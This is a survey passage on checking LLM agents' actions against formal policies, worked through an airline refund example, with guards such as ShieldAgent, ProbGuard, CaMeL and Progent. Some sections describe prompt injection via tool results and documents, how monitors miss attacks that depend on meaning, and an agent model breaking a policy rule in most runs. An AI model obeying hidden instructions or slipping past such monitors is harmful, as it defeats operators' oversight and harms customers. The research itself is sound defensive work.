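For Llama 3.1-8B, training raised the share of parseable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and repairs then raised it only slightly further, to 80.7%. For GPT-OSS-20B, training lowered the share from 37.5% to 29.7%, and repairs only brought it back to 37.6%.

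### Errors that a planner can't reveal

Jiang and colleagues give an example of an error that planners expose well. A model describes a delivery task but leaves out the road between two places. The truck can't move, the planner finds no plan, and its report leads the model to the missing fact. The refund example contains errors of this kind and others that leave no sign:

| Error in the PDDL files | Result from the planner |
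|---|---|
| `refund` uses an undeclared predicate | syntax error |
| The initial state omits `(payment-held B17)` | no plan |
| `refund` requires `signed-off`, which no action adds | no plan |
| `refund` doesn't require approval | a plan |
| The initial state wrongly lists B17 as approved | a plan |
| `refund` fails to delete `payment-held` | a plan |
| The goal is `(cancelled B17)` instead of `(refunded B17)` | a plan |

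Whenever the intended precondition, "cancelled and approved", is true, the faulty one, "cancelled or approved", is true as well. If the effects stay the same, every plan that works under the intended rule therefore also works under the faulty one. Loosening a precondition can add plans, but it can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. Testing whether a plan exists can therefore expose rules that forbid too much, but not rules that permit too much.

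This makes it risky to repair a policy using planner feedback. When no supervisor is on duty, the planner should find no refund plan for B17, but a repair loop that treats every unsolvable problem as a mistake may remove the approval requirement to create one. Jiang and colleagues kept only solvable problems in their benchmark, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

Tests that must fail can expose a rule that permits too much. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses two kinds of test plan to guide a model in repairing a flawed action model. A positive plan must run and reach the goal. A negative plan must run up to a stated step and fail there. In the airline example, `cancel`, `approve`, `refund` would be a positive plan, and `cancel`, `refund` would be a negative plan that should fail at step 2. The faulty `or` allows both plans, so only the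 negative plan exposes it. Someone who knows the policy still has to think of that negative plan.

### Checking plans and policies in logic

A language model can also translate a plan itself into logic. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 turn each English plan, with its actions and starting conditions, into a state machine and its goal into a formula of temporal logic. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a state machine, then determined whether the plan reached the goal. The translation didn't yield a verdict for 6.9% of plans, and the verdicts were right for 95.9% of the rest. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6% of the time and took a third as long.

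The tasks were simple enough for GPT-5 to judge on its own, so the translation mainly added chances for error. Some state machines passed the check even though they didn't fully reflect the plan. The model also wrote a new formalisation for every plan, so there is no fixed set of rules for a person to review.

Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial service from Amazon Web Services, translates a policy once and reuses the result. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it checks a chatbot's answers about the policy:

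1. A language model translates the policy document, passage by passage, into a set of logical rules M.
2. The company's staff can inspect, test and correct the rules.
3. For each question and answer, three language models separately translate the text into premises P and a conclusion C.
4. An SMT solver tests whether the three translations agree in meaning. By default, ARc approves nothing unless all three do.
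5. ARc approves the answer as valid only if C follows from M and P together.

The solver can find possibilities that a language model overlooks. In one example, a park's policy combines a seasonal price, a discount for seniors, a processing fee, credits and tax. A chatbot tells a senior that 35.40 dollars isn't enough to get in. The solver finds that buying 15 dollars' worth of credits for 9 dollars brings the total down to 35.34 dollars. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

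An and colleagues tested ARc with rules that nobody had corrected, on 563 answers judged three times each. They compared it with a panel of three language-model judges that had to be unanimous:

| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
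| Three language-model judges | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |

"Soundness" here is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which is a measured rate rather than a provable property like a planner's soundness. A service that approved nothing would score 100%. ARc approved only 15% of the valid answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, compared with one in 13 for the judges. Requiring three matching translations made ARc safer mainly because it approved fewer answers. The researchers consider the low approval rate acceptable in regulated industries, where a rejected answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a human.

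The three translations also guard against errors in translating the answer, but not against errors in M. Suppose M contains the faulty `or`, and a chatbot says that a customer with a cancelled but unapproved booking can have a refund. If all three models translate this answer correctly, it follows from M, and ARc approves a wrong answer with full confidence.

The rules in M therefore need human review, and the researchers tried this on Ryanair's refund policy. The document first says that customers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The automatic translation turned these into two separate rules:

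- operated ∧ ¬travelled → ¬refund
- denied boarding → refund

For a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, the rules contradict each other. The solver detected the conflict and identified both rules, so a reviewer knows what to fix. If the translation had missed the exception altogether, the solver would have found no conflict, because the first rule alone is consistent, and ARc would have rejected a correct answer about denied boarding.

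After human reviewers spent several hours working on the rules, ARc approved 45% of the valid answers instead of 25%, and wrong approvals fell from two to zero. But only 18 of the 62 test answers should have been rejected, so zero wrong approvals is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15% on such answers. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules.

*interwhen* (2026) also has language models turn policies into checking programs, and uses the proof language Lean to verify the programs. This leaves less for a person to inspect, but a person still has to confirm that the formal specification matches the policy text, because Lean could correctly verify a program against a specification that contains the faulty `or`.

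### Reading the rules back in ordinary language

Few people who know an airline's refund policy can read PDDL or logic, so a reviewer may need a translation back into English. If a language model writes the translation, the translation can hide the error. The model might summarise the faulty precondition as "cancelled and approved bookings can be refunded", which the reviewer would approve because it almost exactly matches the original sentence.

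ARc avoids this by using fixed templates such as "if … then …". A template would give "if the airline holds the payment, and the booking is cancelled or approved, then the agent may refund it", and a careful reader can spot the "or". This back-translation exposes wrong conditions, reversed comparisons and wrong amounts. It is worse at exposing omissions, because the reader has to notice what is missing. It also can't show whether `approved` is grounded, because the English word is the same whoever supplied the value.

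Describing each rule faithfully may not be enough when many rules interact. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied rules about who may use which files and services in a cloud system. They found that language models explained such rules fluently but couldn't reason precisely about what the rules allowed, even when working from their own explanations. Their tool uses automata to work out which requests a policy allows, and a language model only simplifies the result. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

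The airline could likewise review cases instead of sentences. ARc's solver can generate test cases from the rules, each with the outcome that the rules imply. For the faulty precondition, one case would be: "B17 is cancelled, the airline holds the payment, and no supervisor has approved a refund. The agent may refund it." A manager can tell that this is wrong without knowing how to read a formula. Two yes-or-no conditions produce only four cases, but 20 produce more than a million, so the reviewer sees only a selection and can catch the error only if the selection includes the faulty case.

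## Where do goals in ordinary language defeat formal preconditions?

The airline knew which bookings its agents may refund, so a reviewer who found the faulty `or` could correct it. Customers' requests also contain conditions that no reviewer could fix this way. Sometimes the agent lacks a fact it needs to tell whether the condition is met. In other cases nobody has decided what the condition requires, so it can't yet be translated into a formal precondition.

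### A reasonable price

A customer writes, "Move me to a later flight if you can find one at a reasonable price." A language model might translate "a reasonable price" as `price <= 150`. A planner can use this condition and a monitor can enforce it, but the 150-euro limit came from the model, even though it appears as a translation of the customer's request.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, calls such terms approximate concepts in *A Lot of Concepts*, a glossary of logic-based AI. One example is Mount Everest, because nobody can say exactly which rocks and ice belong to it. It may have an exact boundary that we only partly know, or there may be "no truth of the matter". In the second case, two geographers working separately would draw different boundaries and would have to talk to agree on one.

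A customer who asks for a reasonable price may or may not have a specific limit. If the customer's employer pays for changes up to 100 euros, a limit exists and the agent can ask what it is. But if the customer has never thought about a limit, a better translation of the request or more data about past purchases would only improve the agent's guess, because there is no limit to discover.

Vague terms still have clear cases. Everest has no sharp boundary, but people definitely first climbed it in 1953. A fee of 10 euros is reasonable for changing a 200-euro booking, and 2,000 euros isn't. The airline could let the agent change the booking if the fee is below a low limit, forbid the change if it is above a high one, and have the agent ask the customer about anything in between.

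Planning researchers also use soft preferences, which rank outcomes instead of accepting or rejecting them. A planner could choose the flight with the lowest total penalty, where w is the cost in euros of each hour's delay after 9:00:

total = price + w · hours of delay

| New flight | Price | Total if w = 2 | Total if w = 5 | Total if w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 180 | 180 | **180** | 180 |
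| 14:00 | 90 | 100 | 115 | 190 |
| 21:00 | 60 | 84 | 120 | 300 |

The best flight is at 21:00 if w is 2, at 14:00 if it is 5 and at 9:00 if it is 20. This removes the vague word, but the customer didn't mention w either. A ranking also always puts some flight first, so without a hard limit the planner would book one even if every price was unreasonably high.

### A goal the customer hasn't finished

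"Cancel B17 and put me on something next week" contains no difficult words, but the customer hasn't chosen a day. The second half might become this PDDL goal:

```
(exists (?f - flight) (and (next-week ?f) (booked-on ?f)))
```

A formal goal that faithfully translates a request for a flight next week also leaves out whatever the request left out, such as the preferred time of day. A planner treats every state that satisfies the goal as equally good, so it may pick a flight at five on Tuesday morning. No precondition rules this out, because the flight exists, has free seats and leaves next week.

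Here the customer still has to make a decision, which the agent can't look up. Flight information helps only by giving the customer options. Someone who would have said "any day" may change their mind on learning that Monday costs twice as much as Thursday.

An agent can handle this by replanning whenever the customer adds something, provided its earlier steps haven't ruled out an option the customer may want. Looking up flights rules nothing out, but cancelling B17 gives up the original flight, which the customer may end up preferring to anything next week. The agent should therefore wait to call `cancel` until the customer has picked a replacement, even though the request mentions cancelling first and the precondition of `cancel` already holds. A monitor can enforce that order once the agent records the customer's choice as a fact.

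### Exceptions that no list covers

A customer writes, "You cancelled my flight, so please refund B17." A supervisor has approved the refund and the airline holds the payment, but the refund can still fail if the customer has closed the card account, a court has frozen it, or the payment system is down. The airline can add each of these cases to the precondition, but it can never list every exception.

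In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) calls the difficulty of listing every precondition the qualification problem and illustrates it with a rowboat. Crossing a river in one requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Adding further conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and the list still isn't complete. *A Lot of Concepts* gives an example from air travel, where the need for a ticket is easy to state, but the need to wear clothes should stay unstated unless it comes up.

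The frame problem is a separate difficulty, which STRIPS avoided by listing only what an action changes. The ramification problem, which concerns the indirect effects of actions, is also separate.

| Problem | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | What does the action leave unchanged? | Refunding B17 doesn't alter the price of B18 |
| Ramification | What else changes as a result? | Cancelling an outward flight may also cancel the return |
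| Qualification | What could prevent the action? | The customer may have closed the card account |

*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that in ordinary logic, a model with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N statements about what doesn't change. An airline agent with 12 tools and 50 properties to track would need nearly 600. Researchers replaced these statements with a default assumption that a property stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the entry describes the technical problem as more or less solved. How a reasoner knows which facts are relevant is still an open question. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update the location of the cup and of any spoon in it.

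McCarthy proposes a default for the qualification problem too. The rule for refunds would say that a refund works unless something prevents it, and separate statements would name the known obstacles:

- If b has no approval, then NO-APPROVAL prevents `refund(b)`.
- If the card account for b is closed, then CLOSED-ACCOUNT prevents `refund(b)`.

Circumscription is the conjecture that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. Let P(z) mean that z prevents the refund of B17, let A(P) be everything known about these obstacles, and let φ be any candidate for the set of obstacles:

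[A(φ) ∧ ∀z (φ(z) → P(z))] → ∀z (P(z) → φ(z))

If a set φ contains only obstacles and fits the facts, then it contains all the obstacles. When B17 is approved and the account is open, the empty set fits the facts, so the agent concludes that nothing prevents the refund. If it later learns that the account is closed, CLOSED-ACCOUNT becomes an obstacle and the conclusion no longer follows. In ordinary logic, by contrast, a new fact never removes an old conclusion.

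The conclusion is correct only if the agent has taken every relevant fact into account. McCarthy observes that in a puzzle about crossing a river, we may assume there is no bridge because the text doesn't mention one. At a real river, that would only be a hypothesis. PDDL's closed-world assumption applies the puzzle's rule to the airline, treating any fact that isn't stated as false. A program can act on such a hypothesis immediately or first look for facts that might overturn it. Looking first is safer for a refund, but the agent has to limit its checks, because it would never issue a refund if it tried to rule out every obstacle.

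Assuming as few obstacles as possible is also not enough. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) shows that this can give absurd results because it ignores causes. Suppose a clerk tries to block the customer's account and the agent then tries to refund B17. We would expect the block to succeed and prevent the refund. But it's also possible that something unknown stopped the clerk from blocking the account and the refund went through. Each explanation contains one obstacle, so counting obstacles can't decide between them. Thielscher's solution treats "this action is blocked" as a fact that is false by default at the start and that earlier actions can make true.

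Language models know many exceptions that no programmer would list, but they still make errors in reasoning about actions, which Wu and Liu (2025) relate to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu had models apply actions one at a time to a state described in English, restating the whole state after each action. With this method, all three models tested answered every question about stacking blocks correctly. In a domain about carrying objects, the method raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions about effects from 90% to 100% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 85% to 60%.

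A better translation of the policy into formal preconditions can't supply exceptions that the policy doesn't contain. More information does help with individual obstacles, such as a closed account. Everyone agrees that a closed account matters once someone mentions it, and if nobody does, the payment system will probably return an error and the agent can replan. An unwritten exception to the policy itself is more dangerous. Suppose the policy denies refunds to passengers who miss a flight, but one passenger missed hers because airline staff sent her to the wrong gate. The payment system will return no error whether the agent grants or refuses the refund.

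### Facts the agent can't observe

Suppose someone writes to an agent, "This is Ana Silva. Please cancel B17 and refund it to my new card." One condition for this refund is that the person typing is the customer. That condition is either true or false and is easy to write as a predicate, but the agent can't check it directly because it sees only text. It can check whether the person knows Ana's date of birth or can read back a code sent to her phone. Code can therefore decide whether the session is authenticated, but not whether the person is Ana, since a relative holding her phone would pass the same test.

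Planning researchers handle missing facts with sensing actions, which change what the agent knows. *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?* (Levesque, 1996) defines a plan as a program that the agent knows at the outset will reach the goal. The agent needn't know what it will find, as long as the program covers each possible result. If the goal is either to refund B17 or to refer the case, one plan is to look up the approval, pay if it exists, and otherwise refer the case to a supervisor. But no sensing action available to the agent reveals who is holding Ana's phone, so it has no plan that it knows will pay only Ana.

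A monitor may also lack access to a fact that is available elsewhere. When Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to score recorded τ²-bench runs, their library held the 37 policy rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. It left out rules that need facts from the benchmark's database, such as a rule about how long ago the customer booked. Giving the monitor more information would solve this, and Agent-C's look-up functions are one way to get it.

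The easiest rules to check aren't necessarily the most important. For example, one of the 37 rules forbids messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs.

An agent may guess a fact that it could look up. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse an agent does when it guesses, using a game in which it has to fetch a coin. The agent knows which of nine rooms contains the coin but not how the rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only with connections it has seen and extends the plan as it explores. An aggressive agent guesses the rest of the map, plans all the way to the coin, and replans when a move fails. Some aggressive agents also received accurate statistics, for instance that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases.

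These are the averages for Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8-27B when they wrote the plans themselves, on 100 tasks each:

| Strategy | Failed attempts per task | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Every model solved at least 99% of the tasks with every strategy. Guessing saved few calls without statistics and about 40% of calls with them, but it always led to far more failures. A hybrid strategy, in which the agent started aggressively and became conservative after some failures, averaged about one failure and 2.9 calls per task with statistics. Because the agent becomes conservative only after failing, this strategy doesn't help an airline if the first failure is a payment to the wrong person.

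The models treated likely connections almost as facts when they wrote PDDL for a classical planner. Basic PDDL cannot express a probability such as 86%, so a model has to include a connection or leave it out. When Gemini was given statistics, its failures from contradicting a connection it had been told about or had observed rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per task. It sometimes put back a likely connection after seeing that it was absent. The airline would make an equivalent mistake if it recorded the person typing as Ana because Ana is usually the one using her account.

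In a second set of tasks, which involved moving household objects, conservative planning again led to fewer failures when the models wrote the plans themselves. But when they wrote PDDL, DeepSeek and Qwen failed more often with the conservative strategy, and neither solved more than 75% of the tasks with either strategy. Gemini solved at least nine tasks with each strategy, but the researchers gave it only ten. Planning only from observed facts doesn't help much if the model translates those facts into PDDL badly.

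Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are costly or irreversible. Their games probably understate its benefit, because a rejected move changed nothing. Even in these games, the agent sometimes noticed a wrong guess late. In 20% of the aggressive planning rounds, a move led to a different room than planned, and nearly all of these rounds ended when a later move failed. An agent that refunds the wrong person might never discover the mistake. The study also doesn't measure the effect of wrong statistics, since the researchers calculated theirs from the test tasks.

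### Whether a message means yes

The agent tells a customer that cancelling B17 costs 40 euros and asks whether to go ahead. The customer replies, "Fine, I suppose I have no choice." The agent has the customer's full reply, but it isn't clear whether the customer has consented.

ContrAgent can test whether a customer's message matches a pattern, such as the word "yes". This works for some replies:

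| Reply | Contains "yes"? | Consent? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, go ahead." | yes | yes |
| "Sure, cancel it." | no | yes |
| "Yes, I saw the fee, but can you waive it?" | yes | no |
| "Fine, I suppose I have no choice." | no | open to dispute |

A longer pattern would handle the second reply, and a language model would probably interpret the third correctly. But two supervisors who knew all the facts and understood every word could still disagree about the last reply. Asking again gives the customer a chance to settle the question, but it doesn't reveal a rule that already covered the first answer.

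*A Lot of Concepts* compares such cases with ambiguities in the law. It may be unclear whether "conspiring to assault a Federal official" covers criminals who wrongly believe that their intended victim is a Federal official. The law still applies in clear cases, and judges interpret it in unclear ones. McCarthy suggests that AI systems should assume by default that a concept is unambiguous in the case at hand. An agent could then accept "Yes, go ahead" without further analysis. But it would still have to notice when a reply is ambiguous, which also depends on what the reply means.

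ContrAgent also missed attacks that depended on meaning in AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in tool results. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs and blocked any call with side effects whose target came from a tool result, hadn't been mentioned by the user, and wasn't legitimate for the task. This reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some distracted the agent from its task, and others affected only what it wrote to the user. An attacker could similarly make the airline's agent falsely tell Ana that she isn't entitled to a refund. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were legitimate values.

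The 5.3% figure also depends on knowing which targets are legitimate. The researchers took these partly from the benchmark's record of what each task should change. An airline has only the customer's request, so it would first have to work out whom the customer meant to pay.

On R-Judge, the collection of safe and unsafe agent records, ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe records, missing about 39 of 301, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Xiao and colleagues describe the misses as semantic, meaning that the harm lay in the content, where a check on tool calls couldn't detect it. Most unsafe behaviour in this collection showed in the structure of the record, although the rules came from the benchmark's own list of risks, which probably helped ContrAgent detect it.

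### Sorting one request

Real requests mix all of these difficulties. Suppose the airline receives this message: "Hi, it's Ana. My mother is in hospital, so I can't fly on Friday. Please cancel B17 and refund me. If that's not possible, move me to a reasonable flight later this month, but ask me first if it costs much."

| Part of the message | What code can check | What code can't check |
|---|---|---|
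| "it's Ana" | The session is logged in to Ana's account | Whether Ana is typing |
| "My mother is in hospital" | The policy lists family illness, and Ana has attached a document | Whether the story is true, or deserves an exception that the policy doesn't list |
| "cancel B17 and refund me" | B17 is Ana's, a supervisor has approved the refund, and the airline holds the payment | Whether some unlisted circumstance should prevent the refund |
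| "If that's not possible" | The agent has a decision on the refund before it changes the flight | Whether Ana would accept a partial refund |
| "a reasonable flight later this month" | The date, the free seats and the price | Which flight is reasonable |
| "ask me first if it costs much" | The agent has asked before making any change that costs money | How much is "much", and whether an unclear reply means yes |

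The rule in the last row is stricter than the one Ana asked for. It requires the agent to ask before every paid change, so code can enforce it without a definition of "much", but the agent will ask some unnecessary questions.

The fourth row shows a problem in the airline's action model, which allows `approve` only after the booking has been cancelled. If the agent cancels B17 and the supervisor then refuses the refund, Ana has neither her money nor a booking to move. The airline needs another action that asks the supervisor for a decision while B17 is still active. A monitor can then enforce the order Ana wants by blocking the cancellation until the supervisor has agreed to the refund.

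## How have systems handled conditions that code cannot decide?

When a customer responds to a 40-euro cancellation fee with "Fine, I suppose I have no choice", the agent still has to decide whether to cancel the booking. A purely symbolic monitor needs a fact such as `fee_accepted`, and code can't reliably derive that fact from the reply. Some systems have a model judge the condition, and others estimate from past runs whether a breach is coming. Others check something easier, such as where data came from or which tools the task needs. The agent can also ask a person.

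### A model judges and logic combines the verdicts

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, describe a guard that checks each action of a web agent against written policies. GPT-4o first extracts rules from the policy documents and writes them in temporal logic. When the agent proposes an action, the guard retrieves the rules for that type of action and uses models and other tools to decide whether each condition in them is true. It then combines the results in a "probabilistic rule circuit", where every rule r has a learned weight θ:

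P(action) ∝ exp(Σ θᵣ · [rule r holds])

The bracket is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it is broken. The guard calculates this probability for taking the action and for not taking it, and allows the action if the difference is at least ε, a tolerance that the user sets.

Suppose the airline has two rules for refunds. "Refund only with approval" has a weight of 2, and "refund only if the customer has accepted the fee" has a weight of 0.5. Not paying breaks neither rule. With ε = −0.3, the results are:

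| Approved? | Fee accepted? | P(pay) − P(don't pay) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | allow |
| yes | no | −0.24 | allow |
| no | yes | −0.76 | block |
| no | no | −0.85 | block |

In the second row, the guard allows a refund that breaks a rule. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules may be wrong, and enforcing them all without exception would block too many harmless actions. But an airline that wants a rule to hold every time has to enforce it outside the circuit.

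Once the truth values and weights are fixed, the verdict follows by calculation, but the truth values themselves come from probabilistic judgments. If a model wrongly classifies the customer as having accepted the fee, the circuit cannot detect the error.

TemporalGuard, which Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, include in a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, applies the same division to conversations. It turns messages into true-or-false propositions and monitors them with temporal logic. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar monitor, with propositions about the user's message, the model's reply and the conversation so far. Each rule is a forbidden pattern. For the airline, one pattern might be

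F (fee_refused ∧ X cancel)

meaning that at some turn the customer refuses the fee and at the next turn the agent cancels. The monitor can report exactly which turns matched the pattern, but a person still has to read the message to find out whether `fee_refused` was true. Propositions about the conversation so far carry an additional risk, since a mistake in one of them can affect every later turn.

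### Twenty checks with a 2% error rate

Errors accumulate when any one of several judgments can block an action. Suppose a task involves 20 independent checks, each of which wrongly blocks a harmless action 2% of the time. The chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

so the agent would interrupt about a third of harmless tasks. To keep the total at 2%, each check could be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. Requiring two checks to object before blocking would reduce false blocks to about 6%, but the guard would then miss any violation that only one check can detect.

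Real checks are rarely independent. If all 20 checks made their mistakes on the same tasks, together they would interrupt only 2% of harmless tasks, but they would probably also miss the same violations.

The ShieldAgent experiments contain a pattern that fits this arithmetic. Chen and colleagues compared their guard with two simpler uses of GPT-4o on recorded runs of web agents. One gave the model the whole policy in a single prompt. The other asked about each rule separately and flagged the run if any answer was "violated". The two figures in each cell are for two types of attack:

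| Method | Safe runs flagged | Violated rules identified | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 7.6% / 6.6% | 31.5% / 31.5% | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| One prompt per rule | 18.1% / 15.0% | 69.0% / 75.0% | 75.3 / 80.1 |
| ShieldAgent | 5.6% / 4.0% | 87.5% / 92.7% | 31.1 / 33.8 |

Asking about each rule found more violations but more than doubled the false alarms. With about 27 queries per run, a false-alarm rate of only 0.7% per query would flag 18% of safe runs if the errors were independent. ShieldAgent avoided most of these false alarms. Its weights probably helped, but it also used specially trained models and other tools to judge the conditions.

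Half a minute is a long time for a customer to wait in a chat. Chen and colleagues also ran the guard alongside a working agent. Among tasks the agent completed successfully, the guard raised the share that complied with the policy from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a code-sharing site, and from 46.8% to 65.3% on a shopping site. These percentages leave out failed tasks, so they don't show how many tasks failed because of the guard.

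### Predicting a breach

In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) try to predict violations before they happen. Prediction could help with a rule like "paid within five days of approval", which an ordinary monitor can't enforce.

ProbGuard reduces each state of a run to a few true-or-false facts and counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another. It adds one to the count of every transition that the domain's rules permit, so that unseen transitions are not treated as impossible. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. A program then calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and ProbGuard intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

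Suppose the airline's records show that an unpaid refund has a 50% chance of being paid on any given day. With k days left, the chance of meeting the deadline is 1 − 0.5ᵏ.

| Days left | Chance of paying in time | Warning if θ = 0.7 | Warning if θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | no | no |
| 4 | 0.94 | no | no |
| 3 | 0.88 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.75 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0.50 | yes | yes |

With θ = 0.9, staff get a warning for every refund still unpaid after two days, which leaves them three days to fix the problem. A quarter of all refunds trigger this warning, and seven out of eight of those would have arrived in time anyway. With θ = 0.7, only one refund in 16 triggers a warning and half of the warnings are justified, but staff have just one day left.

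The calculation is deterministic, but it relies on the chain being a good model. A refund still unpaid after three days may be stuck because the customer has closed the account, in which case its real chance of arriving on time is much lower than 0.75. The chain can't represent this unless its states include the reason for the delay. ProbGuard also needs an expert to define which states are unsafe, so it can help with uncertainty about the future but not with the meaning of "reasonable" or "accepted".

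Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. After a warning, it either halted the robot or added a description of the risk to the model's prompt and let the model reconsider. The figures are percentages:

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |
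| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |

Dantas and colleagues cite this study in their survey's abstract for a 65.37% reduction in unsafe actions. The number is correct, but it is a relative reduction, from 40.63% to 14.07%, and applies only when the model reconsiders. Completed tasks also fell by a fifth, which the abstract omits. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed percentages add up to 100, which suggests that each run was counted as one or the other. If so, about 38% of runs with reconsideration ended safely without finishing the task.

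Reconsidering was better than halting. At similar completion rates, 14.1% of outcomes were unsafe when the model reconsidered, compared with 29.2% when the robot halted at the lowest threshold. However, the added warning is only advice, so the robot may still take the unsafe action.

The probabilities don't come with a formal guarantee either. Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded runs, the estimate will be within a chosen distance of the true value with a chosen confidence. They calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, but they used only 30 per task. They also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It raised false alarms on none of the safe drives with the threshold θ at 0.3, on 75% of them at 0.5, and on all of them at 0.7. An airline would therefore have to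 choose its threshold from its own records.

### Checking where data came from

Suppose Ana attaches a letter with an account number in it to her refund request. Code can't determine whether Ana wants the money sent to that account, but it can record whether the number came from her booking or from the letter.

CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind against instructions hidden in documents and tool results, relies on such records. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

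1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values such as an account number.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, policies written in Python inspect the labels and allow or deny the call.

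An instruction hidden in the letter can't add a payment to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the letter. It might still change the account number that the quarantined model extracts, but the label remains correct, so a policy that accepts only accounts from the booking database will deny the refund.

The system tracks the labels and applies the policies deterministically, but the privileged model may still fail to write a useful plan, and the quarantined model may extract the wrong value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that the plan language keeps features of Python, such as dynamic typing and exceptions, that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

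CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which is a problem in customer service. Ana's message is good evidence of what she wants, but not of whether a supervisor has approved it. The airline would have to label her wishes as trusted and her claims about the booking as untrusted, even when both occur in the same sentence.

A value's origin also doesn't always show whether the agent should use the value. Ana may have a good reason to want her refund paid to the account in the letter, and the account in the booking database may be out of date. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT, on 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs and treats a value as untrusted if it can't determine the value's origin in advance.

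| Tasks | Number | Completed with CaMeL | Blocked by both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack messaging | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 5 |
| Total | 97 | 49 | 17 |

None of these tasks contained an attack, so the 17 blocks stopped harmless work. In banking, the setting closest to refunds, the blocks affected more than a third of the tasks. Another 22 tasks failed with both systems because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't run the model without a defence, so we can't tell how many of the 97 tasks it would otherwise have completed.

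### Limiting what the agent may touch

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also avoid asking what a document or customer means, but they control which tool calls the agent can make. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted calls. For Ana's refund, the first policy might be:

- allow `look_up` if the booking is B17
- allow `cancel` if the booking is B17
- allow `refund` if the booking is B17 and the amount is at most 200

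Ordinary code compares every call with this list and blocks anything that no rule permits. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. An SMT solver then checks whether the new policy P′ permits any call that the old policy P did not. If A(P) is the set of calls that P permits, the update takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the look-up shows that B17 cost 180 euros, the model can lower the limit from 200 to 180 without approval. Adding `bank_transfer` would permit new calls, so it requires approval. Shi and colleagues call this property "monotonic confinement". It holds even if a hidden instruction has misled the model that proposes the update.

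The solver can show that an updated policy is no broader than the previous one, but not that the first version was right. If the model misread Ana's request and permitted refunds on every booking, the policy could stay that broad throughout the session. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to the customer, or prevent a harmful call that the policy permits.

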